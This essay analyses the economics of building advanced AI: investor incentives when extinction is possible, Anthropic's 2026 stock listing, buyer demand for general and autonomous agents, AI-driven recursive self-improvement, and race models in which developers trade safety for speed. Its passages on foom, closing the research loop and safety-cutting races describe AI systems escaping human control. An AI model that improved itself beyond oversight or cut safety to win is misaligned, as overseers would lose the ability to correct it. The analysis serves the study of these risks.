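This can favour the more dangerous of two research plans. Suppose a cautious plan has a 20 per cent chance of riches and an 80 per cent chance of ordinary failure, which falls short of the 28 per cent chance of riches needed to break even. A reckless plan has a 20 per cent chance of riches, a 40 per cent chance of ordinary failure and a 40 per cent chance of foom. Investors leave out foom because they could not regret their choice if it happened. They therefore put the chance of riches at 20/60, or 33 per cent, and fund the reckless plan, although it is no more likely than the cautious one to make anyone rich. In Miller's own example, every failure destroys humanity, so no other company's shares are likely to do better.

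Luke Muehlhauser, the interviewer, objects that investors can refuse to fund something that may kill them. Miller responds by comparing the investment to a mine that probably contains a precious metal but may also contain a monster capable of destroying civilisation. If one investor refuses, someone who does not believe in the monster will take their place, and if this mine never opens, someone else will eventually dig there. The investor bears the risk either way, so they may as well share the profit. A selfish investor therefore considers only how much their own money changes the chance of disaster, and for most people that change is almost nothing.

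That answer works for a pension saver with a few shares, but it is much weaker for a fund or supplier that provides a tenth of the capital, or for a government that can stop every company at once.

The argument applies to good outcomes too. Investors gain nothing financially from making a moneyless utopia more likely, so Miller thinks a company might deliberately make its software incompatible with a framework for friendly AGI. The company could still adopt such a framework if that made ordinary failure less likely.

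Robin Hanson, in a comment printed with Miller's chapter, accepts Miller's logic but calls the assumptions "quite extreme, and quite unlikely". Miller imagines one company that develops the whole system in a single step and transforms the world overnight. Hanson instead expects an industry in which each firm makes a small part of the product and each innovation adds a little to that part. He thinks a private company is more likely than a listed one to attempt an ambitious AI project. By his figures, a controlling shareholder manages 83.2 per cent of private firms, and such an owner would probably consider outcomes in which money loses its value.

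Miller concedes that his analysis is worthless to anyone who thinks a foom sufficiently unlikely, and that the history of technology supports Hanson. But he sees a significant chance that a human-level system would become vastly more intelligent within days. The system would find an improvement to its own code, make an altered copy and test it. If the copy was more intelligent, it would take over and find improvements that the original had missed. The process would then repeat.

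The industry of 2026 looks more like Hanson's description, with several developers selling successively better models, although each large developer builds a whole general model rather than a small part of one. Part of Miller's argument holds even if progress is gradual. Investors who cannot affect a disaster can rationally ignore it if it would make all their investments worthless, whether it takes a day or ten years. A high share price is therefore not evidence that investors think the company's plans are safe. Fear of extinction would give them a reason to save less, but not to switch from one company's shares to another's.

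### The stock market's answer

Until 2026, no frontier developer had asked the general public for money. SpaceX raised $75 billion in June by selling shares at $135 each. The share price rose above $200, fell to about $108, and was back to roughly where it started by the time Anthropic listed on 19 November, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). Anthropic's listing is a better test of whether investors will pay for AI because the company, unlike SpaceX, sells little else.

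Its accounts looked terrible by some measures and fairly healthy by others. The figures below, in billions of dollars, come from Sacra, Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* and NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Boasts $16B In H1 Sales Despite $80.7B Net Loss*. Some of the quarterly figures are calculated by subtraction.

| 2026 | Revenue | Computing and infrastructure | Operating result | Net result |
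|---|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | 4.7 | 3.4 | −1.7 | −14.4 |
| Second quarter | 11.6 | 5.6 | +1.0 | −66.3 |
| Third quarter | 17.0 | 9.9 | −0.6 | −23.3 |
| Nine months | 33.2 | 18.8 | −1.3 | −104.0 |

A non-cash accounting charge of about $94.3 billion makes up most of the net loss. Anthropic had raised money through notes that investors could convert into shares, and through other instruments. As the company's valuation soared, these claims on it became more valuable, and accounting rules treat that increase as a loss. The operating result is a better measure of the business. Anthropic's operations brought in $6.6 billion of cash over the nine months, though NDTV Profit notes that the timing of customers' and suppliers' payments had helped in the first half.

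Financial Express reports that some investors had valued Anthropic at around $2 trillion, then lowered that to about $1.5 trillion after seeing more of its finances. Demand for the shares was still strong. Anthropic priced them at $83, above its planned range of $70 to $78. They opened at $111.50 and closed the first day at $97.17, 17 per cent above the offer price. Hindustan Times reports that the company was then worth $1.3 trillion, or $1.8 trillion including shares that employees and others may still receive.

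The offering and a private sale to business partners raised more than $107 billion. Anthropic received about $105 billion of that before fees, and the founders received most of the rest. Anthropic's share, added to the cash, investments and unused credit it had in September, came to about $250 billion. That would cover roughly two and a half years of its computing commitments if revenue paid for everything else.

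The price then fell to $73.85 on 25 November and closed at $126 on 4 December, according to the German investor article *Anthropic Aktie* (2026). It rose about 70 per cent in those nine days, during which Anthropic published no new accounts. The biggest daily gain, almost 16 per cent, came on 30 November, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay training its next large model by six weeks for safety reasons. Investors evidently did not see a short delay as a disaster, but their reaction to it is hard to isolate because a large share index also admitted Anthropic that day, which forces some funds to buy the shares.

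At $126 a share, the company was worth about $1.66 trillion. In the break-even example, a developer certain to succeed would earn $230 billion a year after computing costs, and ten years of that is worth $1.41 trillion today. Anyone who paid $126 must therefore expect higher profits than in the example, expect them to last longer or accept a return below 10 per cent. MarketBeat's *Anthropic PBC (NASDAQ:ANT) Shares Climb 4.1%* lists analysts' price targets from $90 to $181.90.

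### Whether it is a bubble

Anthropic sold its shares in a falling market. CoreWeave, Nebius and IREN, which rent out AI computing power, lost more than 30 per cent in October as investors worried about debt and the cost of expansion. By 19 November the technology-heavy Nasdaq index had fallen more than 11 per cent since early October. Investors were also reacting to the resignation of Nvidia's chief executive and to elections that made stricter regulation more likely. OpenAI had already put off its own listing after a security incident.

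People who call the boom a bubble mean that future earnings will not justify today's prices and spending. Their best evidence is that Anthropic has fixed costs and an income that could fall. It owes $70.7 billion for the year to September 2027, but customers had contracted for only $13.8 billion of future revenue. Usage-based sales make up 79 per cent of its revenue, and if customers cut back, Anthropic will still have to pay for its computing.

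Critics also object to circular financing, in which suppliers invest in a customer that spends the money on their products. AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and the chip manufacturer TSMC bought the $26 billion of shares in the private sale, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut*. Several of them sell chips or computing power to Anthropic. That sum is more than a third of the next year's computing bill but less than 3 per cent of the total commitments. Investment from suppliers could therefore keep Anthropic going for some months, but it could not replace revenue from customers.

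Strong demand for the shares is weaker evidence than it looks. The Korea Times quotes an estimate that index funds, which buy whatever is in an index, will take up to 30 per cent of the shares offered by the end of the year. Anthropic and its founders sold only about 7 per cent of the company, so a small number of buyers set the price for all of it. More shares become available for sale on 15 December.

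The case against a bubble rests mainly on revenue. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to about $80 billion ten months later. The company spent 251 per cent of its revenue on computing and infrastructure in early 2025, but only 57 per cent in the first nine months of 2026. The entrepreneur Lucas Wyland Walter told Observer that 4 per cent more revenue, or 7 per cent less spending on computing, would have eliminated the nine-month operating loss. A company that close to breaking even probably has some prospect of profit. But Walter worries that each additional dollar spent on computing may bring in less than the one before.

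Investors also distinguish between AI companies more than they would in a mania. On 4 December, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's revenue was running at about $50 billion a year, nearly 20 per cent below its target. Nvidia, Broadcom and AMD fell by around 8 per cent that day, while Anthropic rose 4.1 per cent, according to *Anthropic Aktie auf Rekordhoch* (2026). Investors can still pay too much for the better company.

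The evidence that demand is strong is better than the evidence that it will pay for commitments of this size. Anthropic's revenue would have to keep growing for years, and its growth has already slowed. Even in a bubble, though, a company that wants to build human-level AI can raise money from overoptimistic investors and spend it on research before they change their minds.

AI companies are in danger when investors lose enthusiasm. Gries and Naudé describe how enthusiasm for expert systems, programs that applied specialists' rules, collapsed at the end of the 1980s and hundreds of AI companies went bankrupt. A similar collapse could now stop even a developer that still had cash, because some of its suppliers borrow money to buy chips and build data centres. The Business Times reports that Anthropic warned in its prospectus that, without such financing, computing capacity it has ordered "may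 be delayed, repriced, reduced, or not delivered".

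## Testing whether buyers want general, autonomous and superhuman systems

Steady revenue from customers is a developer's best protection against a collapse in investors' enthusiasm, but a large market for AI isn't necessarily a market for human-level AI. An accountancy firm that wants its invoices sorted will pay for software that can do nothing else. A developer has a profit motive to build human-level AI only if generality or autonomy brings in extra money, or if the developer has its own use for such a system. It needs a separate reason to build superhuman AI, since buyers will pay nothing extra for superhuman ability in much of the work they want done.

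### One general model or many specialised ones

The engineer Eric Drexler made the best-known case against generality in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He expected developers to produce a growing collection of AI services, each doing a bounded task with bounded time and resources. One service might translate documents, another might design circuits, and others would develop new services on demand. Together they could do anything a human-level or superhuman system could, although no single service would be generally intelligent. Drexler thought developers would prefer to work this way because a system with one task is easier to build, test and control.

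The main commercial argument for a general model is that its developer pays to build it only once. Suppose, with invented figures, that a specialised model costs $50 million to build, while a general model costs $5 billion plus $5 million to adapt to each use. The general model becomes cheaper at about 111 uses. At 200 uses it costs $6 billion, compared with $10 billion for 200 specialised models. The general model also serves thousands of small uses for which nobody would build a separate product, such as turning a parish's handwritten burial records into a spreadsheet.

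Specialised models cost less to run, but a job needs a high volume of tasks for the savings to cover the cost of building one. If the general model costs 2 cents a task and a specialised one 0.2 cents, switching saves $1.8 million a year on 100 million annual tasks and $90 million on 5 billion. The larger saving would pay for the specialised model in about six months. We should therefore expect specialised models for a few enormous, repetitive jobs and general models for most other things.

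General models have often outperformed specialised ones on the tasks the specialised models were built for. In 2023 the financial data company Bloomberg trained BloombergGPT on a huge archive of financial documents. Within months, *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?* (Li et al., 2023) found that OpenAI's GPT-4 answered questions about company reports much more accurately than BloombergGPT. In medicine, *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?* (Nori et al., 2023) reported that GPT-4, given carefully designed prompts, answered 90.2 per cent of a set of medical exam questions correctly, compared with 86.5 per cent for Google's specialised Med-PaLM 2.

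OpenAI repeated the comparison with its own systems in *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025). Its engineers had tuned one model for the International Olympiad in Informatics and written a special procedure for choosing which answers to submit. A later general model, o3, beat it without using that procedure.

These specialised systems were all language models, so a better general language model could replace them. The pattern is weaker evidence about a system such as AlphaFold, which learned from protein data and has a design suited to proteins. Li and colleagues also found that small models tuned for one job, such as picking out names in financial text, could still beat GPT-4.

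Many buyers don't need the best model for most of their work. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *FrugalGPT*, sent each question to a cheap model first and passed it to a more expensive one only if the answer looked unreliable. In their tests, this matched GPT-4's accuracy at up to 98 per cent lower cost. A buyer who does this still needs the expensive model, but pays for it much less often.

Drexler was partly right about how the products would work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes agents that run code and delegate hours of work to other agents, which looks a lot like a collection of services. But the same general model can do many of the jobs in that collection. The developer sells what look like specialised products and has a strong reason to make the model behind them as general as it can, mainly to spread the cost. Spreading the cost is a reason to cover more kinds of work,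 but it doesn't require the model to do all of them as well as a person.

### Systems that act and systems that advise

Drexler's services run only when given a task, whereas an autonomous system decides what to do next. The independent writer Gwern Branwen argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that agents, which act, will outcompete tools, which only advise.

His economic argument is that a person who has to approve every step is slow and expensive. An advertising auction finishes in a fraction of a second, so software that recommended a bid and waited for a manager to approve it would never win one. As machines get faster and better, the person accounts for more of the remaining delay, and a competitor gains more by removing that person.

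Gwern also argues that acting makes a system more intelligent. A system that can choose which experiment to run, which data to study or how long to think about a problem learns more than one that passively receives data. If so, a developer might train an agent even for customers who only want advice, because the agent would give better advice.

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith considered AI systems that have advanced abilities, make and carry out plans, and understand how their actions affect the world. He gave a 65 per cent chance that building them would be possible and affordable by 2070 and, if so, an 80 per cent chance that there would be strong incentives to build and deploy them. These estimates imply a 52 per cent chance of both.

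These are one person's judgements, and only part of the 80 per cent concerns what buyers want. Carlsmith thinks planning is useful for many tasks, but he also thinks that training planners may be the easiest way to make a capable system, and that planning may emerge in training unintentionally. In the last two cases, a customer could get an autonomous system without asking for one. AI Impacts' *How large are economic incentives for agentic AI over tool AI?* also judges that systems which pursue preferences will often be more commercially desirable than tools, but offers no evidence.

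The usual objection is that buyers want control and reliability. Even small error rates compound over a long task. A system that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time, and cannot correct its mistakes, completes 100 steps without an error only 37 per cent of the time. Kwa and colleagues (2025) found in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* that Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded half the time at tasks that take a skilled person about an hour, but 80 per cent of the time only at tasks that take about 15 minutes. Newer models manage far longer tasks, but buyers still need to know how often they succeed.

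The reliability a buyer needs depends on the cost of a mistake. Suppose an employee costs $60 an hour and a task takes an hour. An AI adviser that costs $1 cuts the work to 30 minutes, for a total of $31. An AI agent costs $3 and needs five minutes of checking, for a total of $8. The agent saves $23 per task compared with the adviser, so it is worth using only if undetected mistakes cost less than $23 per task on average. If a mistake costs $500 to fix, the buyer can accept one in about 22 tasks. If it costs $50,000, the buyer can accept one in about 2,200.

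Gwern's argument is therefore strongest where speed matters or mistakes do little harm. It's weaker for a surgeon or a bank's payments department, who may prefer the adviser for years after an agent becomes cheaper. Competition puts pressure on cautious buyers to automate, but a rival that automates too early may go bankrupt first.

### What buyers have paid for

Programming was an obvious place for agents to succeed, because a programmer can test the agent's work and undo a bad change before any customer sees it. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, passed $1 billion of annualised revenue in November 2025 and $2.5 billion by February 2026, according to Inter Capital, an investor site. Anthropic's total annualised revenue was $9 billion at the end of 2025, so Claude Code accounted for more than a tenth of it.

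PitchBook considers Claude Code a better defence against competitors than Anthropic's lead on programming tests, and credits it with 54 per cent of business use of AI for coding. Inter Capital puts Claude's share at 42 to 54 per cent and OpenAI's at about 21 per cent. Companies evidently pay for software that carries out programming work, in addition to software that suggests code.

Buyers who give agents more autonomy still keep the power to intervene. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic reported that new users of Claude Code let it act without approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupted it more often. They had moved from approving each step to watching for trouble. Software engineering made up about half of the agent activity in Anthropic's data, and other professions were far behind.

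In customer service, where the users are members of the public, the Swedish payments company Klarna settled on an autonomous system for ordinary questions and people for the rest. It announced in 2024 that an AI assistant was doing the work of 700 people. In 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, admitted that cost-cutting had lowered quality, and Klarna began hiring again so that customers could always reach a person. It kept the assistant, which it later said was doing the work of more than 800 people.

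Surveys suggest that large companies are adopting agents faster than they are profiting from AI. McKinsey, a consulting firm, reported in *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026) that 40 per cent of companies with revenue above $1 billion were scaling agents (going beyond a trial), up from 27 per cent a year earlier. But the share of companies reporting any effect of AI on operating profit was flat at 37 per cent.

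The two figures measure different things. The profit question covers all AI, including chatbots, and executives are guessing when they attribute a company's profit to one technology. Profit could also stay flat even if AI saves money, because competition forces companies to pass their savings on to customers. A company in that position can't stop paying for AI without falling behind, so the developer keeps its revenue. If profit is flat because agents don't work well enough, buyers will eventually cancel. The survey can't distinguish between these explanations, and Anthropic's $80 billion of annualised revenue is compatible with both for a year or two.

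Buyers have shown that they want more autonomy than a chatbot offers, at least in programming. Nobody has yet shown that buyers want a system that chooses its own goals or runs a department unsupervised. A developer interested only in profit would probably keep making agents that can do longer tasks, and would sell ways to supervise them too.

### Machines that imitate workers

Even a buyer who wants an autonomous system may not need it to resemble a human worker. In *The Turing Trap* (2022), named after Alan Turing's test of whether a machine can pass for a person, the economist Erik Brynjolfsson distinguishes AI that replaces workers from AI that lets them do new things. He calls the preference for human-like machines a trap because replacement weakens workers' bargaining power, and people who have lost economic power may also lack the political power to change course.

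Brynjolfsson also thinks imitation is unambitious. He imagines the mythical inventor Daedalus automating every job in ancient Greece. Pottery and tunics would have been almost free, but nobody would have had antibiotics or aeroplanes. He thinks most of technology's value comes from things people could never do unaided.

Engineers, managers and politicians nevertheless have reasons to favour replacing workers. Engineers find human performance a convenient target, and managers can replace a worker without redesigning the whole business. Politicians in many countries tax wages more heavily than machines. *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?* (Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo, 2020) estimates that the United States taxes labour at more than 25 per cent but software and equipment at about 5 per cent.

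As a simplified example, suppose a worker earns $100 for a job and the employer's total tax on that is 28 per cent, so the job costs the employer $128. A machine that does the same job costs $115 to provide and is taxed at 5 per cent, so the employer pays $120.75. The employer buys the machine, although it uses $15 more of society's resources than the worker would.

Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo call machines that barely outperform the workers they replace "so-so" technologies. Self-service checkouts are an example, since customers take over much of the work. They argue in *The Wrong Kind of AI?* (2020) that companies invest too much in replacing workers and too little in creating new tasks for them. For example, a teacher could use AI to design a different lesson for each pupil, and the school might then want more teachers.

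One reply is that the same system can replace some workers and help others. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2023), in *The Turing Transformation*, point out that satellite navigation automated London taxi drivers' expert knowledge of the streets, which allowed many more people to work as drivers. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023) offers direct evidence that software can imitate people and still complement them. The study covered about 5,000 customer support workers whose software suggested replies based on what the best workers did. Productivity rose by 14 per cent on average and by about a third among the least experienced, while the best workers gained little.

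The tool in that study gave advice. If a system can do the whole job, an employer can choose whether to keep the novice, and making a tool better for novices is also a step towards replacing them. The reply therefore applies better to today's assistants than to human-level AI.

A company that cares only about profit will consider demand rather than what society should want. Brynjolfsson and Acemoglu both predict strong demand for machines that replace workers, even where something else would create more value. An employer already has a salary budget, a job description and a way of judging the work, so a machine that fits the job is easy to sell. But no employer will pay much more for it than the wage, a limit that doesn't apply to a system that does something no employee can do.

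### Where superhuman performance earns more

Being better than the best human is valuable mainly where small differences in performance decide who gets the reward. In *The Economics of Superstars* (1981), Sherwin Rosen explained how this affects people's earnings. A slightly better singer can earn vastly more than the next best because recordings let everyone listen to the better one, and software is even easier to copy than a recording.

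Trading is the purest case, because traders profit by being right before others. Renaissance Technologies, a hedge fund company run largely by mathematicians, reportedly earned an average of 66 per cent a year before fees in its Medallion fund from 1988 to 2018. But the fund had to stay small, because larger trades would have moved prices and removed the opportunities it profited from. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2022), in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, estimate that traders make about $5 billion a year worldwide from being slightly faster than others in share markets. That would be a lot of money for a hedge fund, but it is under 2 per cent of the $320 billion a year that a successful developer earns in the earlier example.

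Security offers a larger market. An attacker needs only one flaw that the defenders missed, so a bank whose experts find 95 per cent of its serious flaws can still be breached. Once criminals can use a superhuman system, a defence that was good enough the year before may be almost useless, and everybody with something to protect will have to buy a better one. But a system that finds flaws can also exploit them, so the developer may have to refuse many customers or answer for what they do with it.

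Better judgement is valuable in drug discovery because failure is expensive. Suppose each drug that enters human trials costs $200 million and 10 per cent succeed, so a company spends $2 billion per approval. A system that picked better candidates and raised success to 20 per cent would halve that cost. With about 50 approvals a year, the industry would save $50 billion a year. Scannell and Bosley (2016) found in *When Quality Beats Quantity* that a small improvement in how well early tests predict results in patients can be worth more than testing ten times as many compounds.

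The developer of a superhuman system might not collect much of the value it creates. In 2024, the drug companies Eli Lilly and Novartis agreed to pay Isomorphic Labs, a sister company of Google DeepMind that builds on AlphaFold, $82.5 million at the start and nearly $3 billion more if the research succeeded. They were willing to pay far more for successful drugs than for superhuman predictions as such. The system was also specialised, and drug trials still take years however good the predictions are.

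Companies have the same problem getting paid for research in general. Rodriguez mentions in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that AI recently helped settle a mathematical problem that had been open for 87 years. Such a result brings publicity, but nobody can patent a theorem, and anyone may use it for free. Superhuman research earns the most for a company that can keep the result secret or build it into its own product.

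For much ordinary work, human level is enough. Once a payroll is correct, an employer gains nothing from a machine that understands payroll better than any accountant, and would rather have one that is cheaper or faster. Chess programs have been superhuman for decades, but Stockfish, one of the strongest, has brought its makers almost no revenue, because copies are free and few people need a program that can beat the world champion.

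Buyers may also struggle to recognise superhuman work. If a system recommends a merger for reasons that no banker can follow, the directors have to trust its track record, and mergers are too rare and too varied for it to build one quickly. Traders find out within days whether a system works, and programmers often within minutes. Superhuman AI is therefore likely to sell first in work where results are quick and easy to measure. A company interested only in profit could serve all these markets with several specialised superhuman systems and a human-level general one, so outside customers alone give it a fairly weak reason to build a single system that beats the best experts at everything.

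### A developer that is its own customer

The strongest commercial reason to build general, autonomous and superhuman systems may be that developers can use them for their own AI research. That research consists largely of writing code and running experiments, and developers already have models that can do much of both. A developer using its model to build a better one doesn't have to find a customer, agree a price or persuade a cautious legal department.

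Anthropic describes how this developed. Until 2023 people wrote all the code and documents. They then used chatbots for short pieces of code and copied the results by hand, and from 2025 agents edited whole files. Agents now run the code themselves. The next stage, which Anthropic calls closing the loop, would work like this:

1. The current model proposes changes to how models learn, writes the code and runs the experiments.
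2. The developer uses the successful changes to train a better model.
3. The better model takes over the research before, or instead of, going on sale.
4. It finds further improvements faster than its predecessor did, and the process repeats.

Recursive self-improvement is researchers' term for the process in which an AI system designs and develops its own successor without people. Anthropic wrote in June 2026 that "we are not there yet" and that it is not inevitable.

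A research system is worth much more to its developer for its speed than for the salaries it saves. According to thezvi, Anthropic had about 5,300 employees in September 2026. Even if half were researchers who cost $1 million a year each, replacing all of them would save about $2.7 billion a year, a small fraction of what Anthropic spends on computing. In the earlier example, imitation cut the present value of ten years of revenue by $1.44 trillion. A research system that preserved the developer's lead would therefore be worth up to that much before its own costs, though much less if rivals had one too.

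Developers treat this as a business plan. According to thezvi's reading of Anthropic's prospectus, closing the loop is the core of the company's strategy, and Anthropic claims that it will lose to its rivals without it. A prospectus has to warn investors about almost everything that could go wrong, so its warnings are not necessarily forecasts. Still, such a warning is unusual for a company whose existing products are selling so well. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that OpenAI is aiming for an AI researcher by March 2028 and describes its progress as strong.

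Anthropic also reported in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development work, up from under 1 per cent in February. People still supervised that work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate who was leading. The rise is still striking, but it measures who does the work and is weak evidence of how much faster the models improve.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing staff. It found that scores on Anthropic's own index of benchmarks had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR ruled out faster growth in the computing power used for training as the cause. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), it attributed about 80 per cent of the speed-up to AI but called that figure very uncertain.

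The result depends on models that Anthropic has not released. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi notes that someone who looked only at public models could argue that progress had jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old rate. That argument is hard to reconcile with the internal models. Anthropic is also using its best products itself before anyone else can buy them.

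There are good reasons to be cautious about the figure. METR itself warned, according to Infobae, that the index favours tasks that are easy to check and that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. METR put the plausible range for the overall speed-up at 1.3 to 3 times. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions partly on the grounds that the information was commercially sensitive and could help others go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). The redactions make the finding harder to check, but they also suggest that Anthropic considers its research methods valuable.

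### Whether the loop sustains itself

Anthropic's safety policy contains a threshold for this kind of acceleration. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains that Anthropic can reach it in two ways. One is to have a model that could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The other is to observe or expect two years of progress in one year, if AI is plausibly responsible for a substantial part of the doubling and further acceleration is likely.

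On 2 November 2026, Anthropic warned investors that it might imminently meet the threshold, and on 10 November it announced that it had. It based that decision on its overall rate of progress and on what it expected from future models. In the system card for Mythos 5.2, a document about the model's abilities and risks dated 9 November, Anthropic judged that this model had not met the threshold, though it was uncertain. It did not think the model was close to replacing its research staff.

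Outsiders also disagree about the timing. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considered it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the threshold by 15 July. Zinner adds that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking they had not. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) concluded from METR's later findings that Anthropic had already crossed it. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment.

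All of this concerns whether AI speeds up research. A self-sustaining loop has to meet a harder condition, because improvements get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. If each new generation of models makes research g times as fast, but the next improvement of the same size takes h times as much work, the time between generations is multiplied by h/g. The table starts with 12 months between generations and holds the number of people and the amount of computing power constant.

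| Research speeds up by (g) | Work grows by (h) | First generation | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 12 months | 10.4 | 9.0 | 7.8 |
| 1.3 | 1.3 | 12 months | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 1.3 | 1.5 | 12 months | 13.8 | 16.0 | 18.4 |

In the last row, AI accelerates research in every generation and progress still slows down. We can't tell from METR's 1.9 which row we are in, because Anthropic was also buying more computing power and employing people throughout. Cotra points out that a naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. A single doubling of speed would not by itself produce that result.

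Anthropic's own figures suggest that people or experiments still limit the speed of much of the research process. Its engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025, and staff who use its best internal model report being about 12 times as productive. Yet measured progress is less than twice as fast. If the 12 is accurate for the tasks AI helps with, and everything else takes as long as before, AI is helping with about 52 per cent of the research process, measured by the time it used to take. Making AI infinitely fast at those tasks would raise the overall speed only from 1.9 to about 2.1 times what it was before. For a much larger speedup, AI would have to take over the remaining 48 per cent.

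The figure of 12 is probably too high. It comes from informal polls, which METR treated as very weak evidence, and people judge their own productivity badly. In METR's 2025 experiment with 16 experienced programmers and 246 tasks, the programmers believed that AI had made them 20 per cent faster, when it had made them 19 per cent slower. The tools are much better now, but the experiment is still a good reason to distrust self-reports.

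Anthropic's staff also told METR that they mainly use AI as an assistant and that it contributes little on its own. METR saw signs that this would soon change. It also found no significant bottleneck that would stop progress over the next 12 months, though it had little confidence in that finding. thezvi reports that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Experts were too cautious until recently, which is a reason to doubt that the loop will stay incomplete for long.

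Computing power may be the bottleneck that matters most to investors. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) used data on four AI companies to estimate whether researchers can make up for a shortage of chips. In one version of their model, researchers can do this easily. In another, which accounts for experiments growing with the largest models, they can't do it at all. If the second version is right, a million automated researchers would spend most of their time waiting for experiments to finish, and their owner would still have to sell coding agents to pay for the chips.

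## Modelling how rivalry changes the speed and the risk

Long before AI, economists used models of patent races to study how companies behave when waiting might let a rival win. Most models of the AI race add the danger of a catastrophe to this work.

### Racing for a prize

In Glenn Loury's *Market Structure and Innovation* (1979), several companies compete for an invention that is worth V to whoever finishes first and nothing to anyone else. Each company spends an amount x at the start, which buys it a hazard rate h(x), its chance per year of finishing. With interest at rate r, its expected profit is

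h(x) × V / (r + total hazard) − x

Total hazard is the sum of all the companies' hazard rates, so a company's expected payoff is lower when its rivals are likely to finish soon. In an example with a prize of $1,000 billion, interest of 5 per cent and h(x) = 0.1√x, with x in billions of dollars, a company has to spend four times as much to double its hazard rate. The results below assume that each company spends whatever is most profitable given what the others spend.

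| Companies | Each spends | All spend | Average time to success | Combined profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | $36bn | $36bn | 20 months | $887bn |
| Two | $125bn | $250bn | 5 months | $728bn |
| Three | $110bn | $331bn | 4 months | $654bn |

A company with no rivals will get the prize eventually, so going faster saves it only interest. Once it has a rival, speed decides who gets the prize, and spending more than triples. A third company makes it more likely that another company will finish first, however much each one spends, so each cuts its budget slightly, from $125 billion to $110 billion. Total spending still rises, from $250 billion to $330 billion. Each dollar also buys more speed on average, because a company's returns diminish as it spends more, and each company is now spending less.

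Most of this money only affects which company wins. Two companies that agreed to maximise their joint profit would each spend about $14 billion and finish in 16 months on average.

In 1980, Tom Lee and Louis Wilde changed one assumption, so that companies pay as they go and stop once somebody wins. With the same numbers, each company's spending keeps rising as rivals are added, from $43 billion a year alone to $1.1 trillion a year with one rival and $1.6 trillion with two. With rivals, though, the race is over in a month or two. AI developers are between the two versions, since they can stop hiring but can't cancel most of their computing contracts.

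The companies in these models have no existing profits to lose. Kenneth Arrow pointed out in 1962 that an established company gains less than a newcomer from an invention that replaces the company's own product. Economists call this the replacement effect. If a developer earns $40 billion a year from its current AI systems, and a human-level system would earn $100 billion a year but make them obsolete, the developer would gain $60 billion a year from building it, while a newcomer would gain $100 billion.

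That argument works only if no competitor can take the old product's profit. Suppose a newcomer that finished first would earn $60 billion a year and reduce the established company's profit to $10 billion. The established company would earn $90 billion a year more by winning than by losing, so it has more reason to hurry than the newcomer. Richard Gilbert and David Newbery made this reply in 1982. Their reply fits AI better than Arrow's original case does, because rivals can overtake an AI developer within months.

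### Cutting safety to go faster

*Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, adds the risk of disaster to a model of the race. In this model, which *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates, each team has a capability c, which is how fast it could build the system without precautions. Each team chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner avoids disaster with probability s.

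A team gets 1 if it wins without a disaster, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team wins safely, where e is "enmity". When e = 1, a team considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

If everyone knows everyone's capability, the size of the leader's lead limits how much safety it can choose without being overtaken. Suppose the leader is ahead by d and chooses safety level s. The runner-up can win by choosing a safety level just below s − d, which gives it an expected payoff of almost s − d. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is (1 − e) × s, where e is the level of enmity. The leader is therefore secure as long as s is no higher than d/e. With a lead of 0.3 and full enmity (e = 1), it chooses a safety level of 0.3, and the chance of disaster is 70 per cent. If enmity is one half, it can choose 0.6, and the chance of disaster falls to 40 per cent.

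The table gives the chance of disaster when capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

| | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Full enmity, nobody knows any capability | 50% | 80% |
| Full enmity, everyone knows all of them | 67% | 83% |
| Half enmity, nobody knows any capability | 0% | 60% |
| Half enmity, everyone knows all of them | 42% | 67% |

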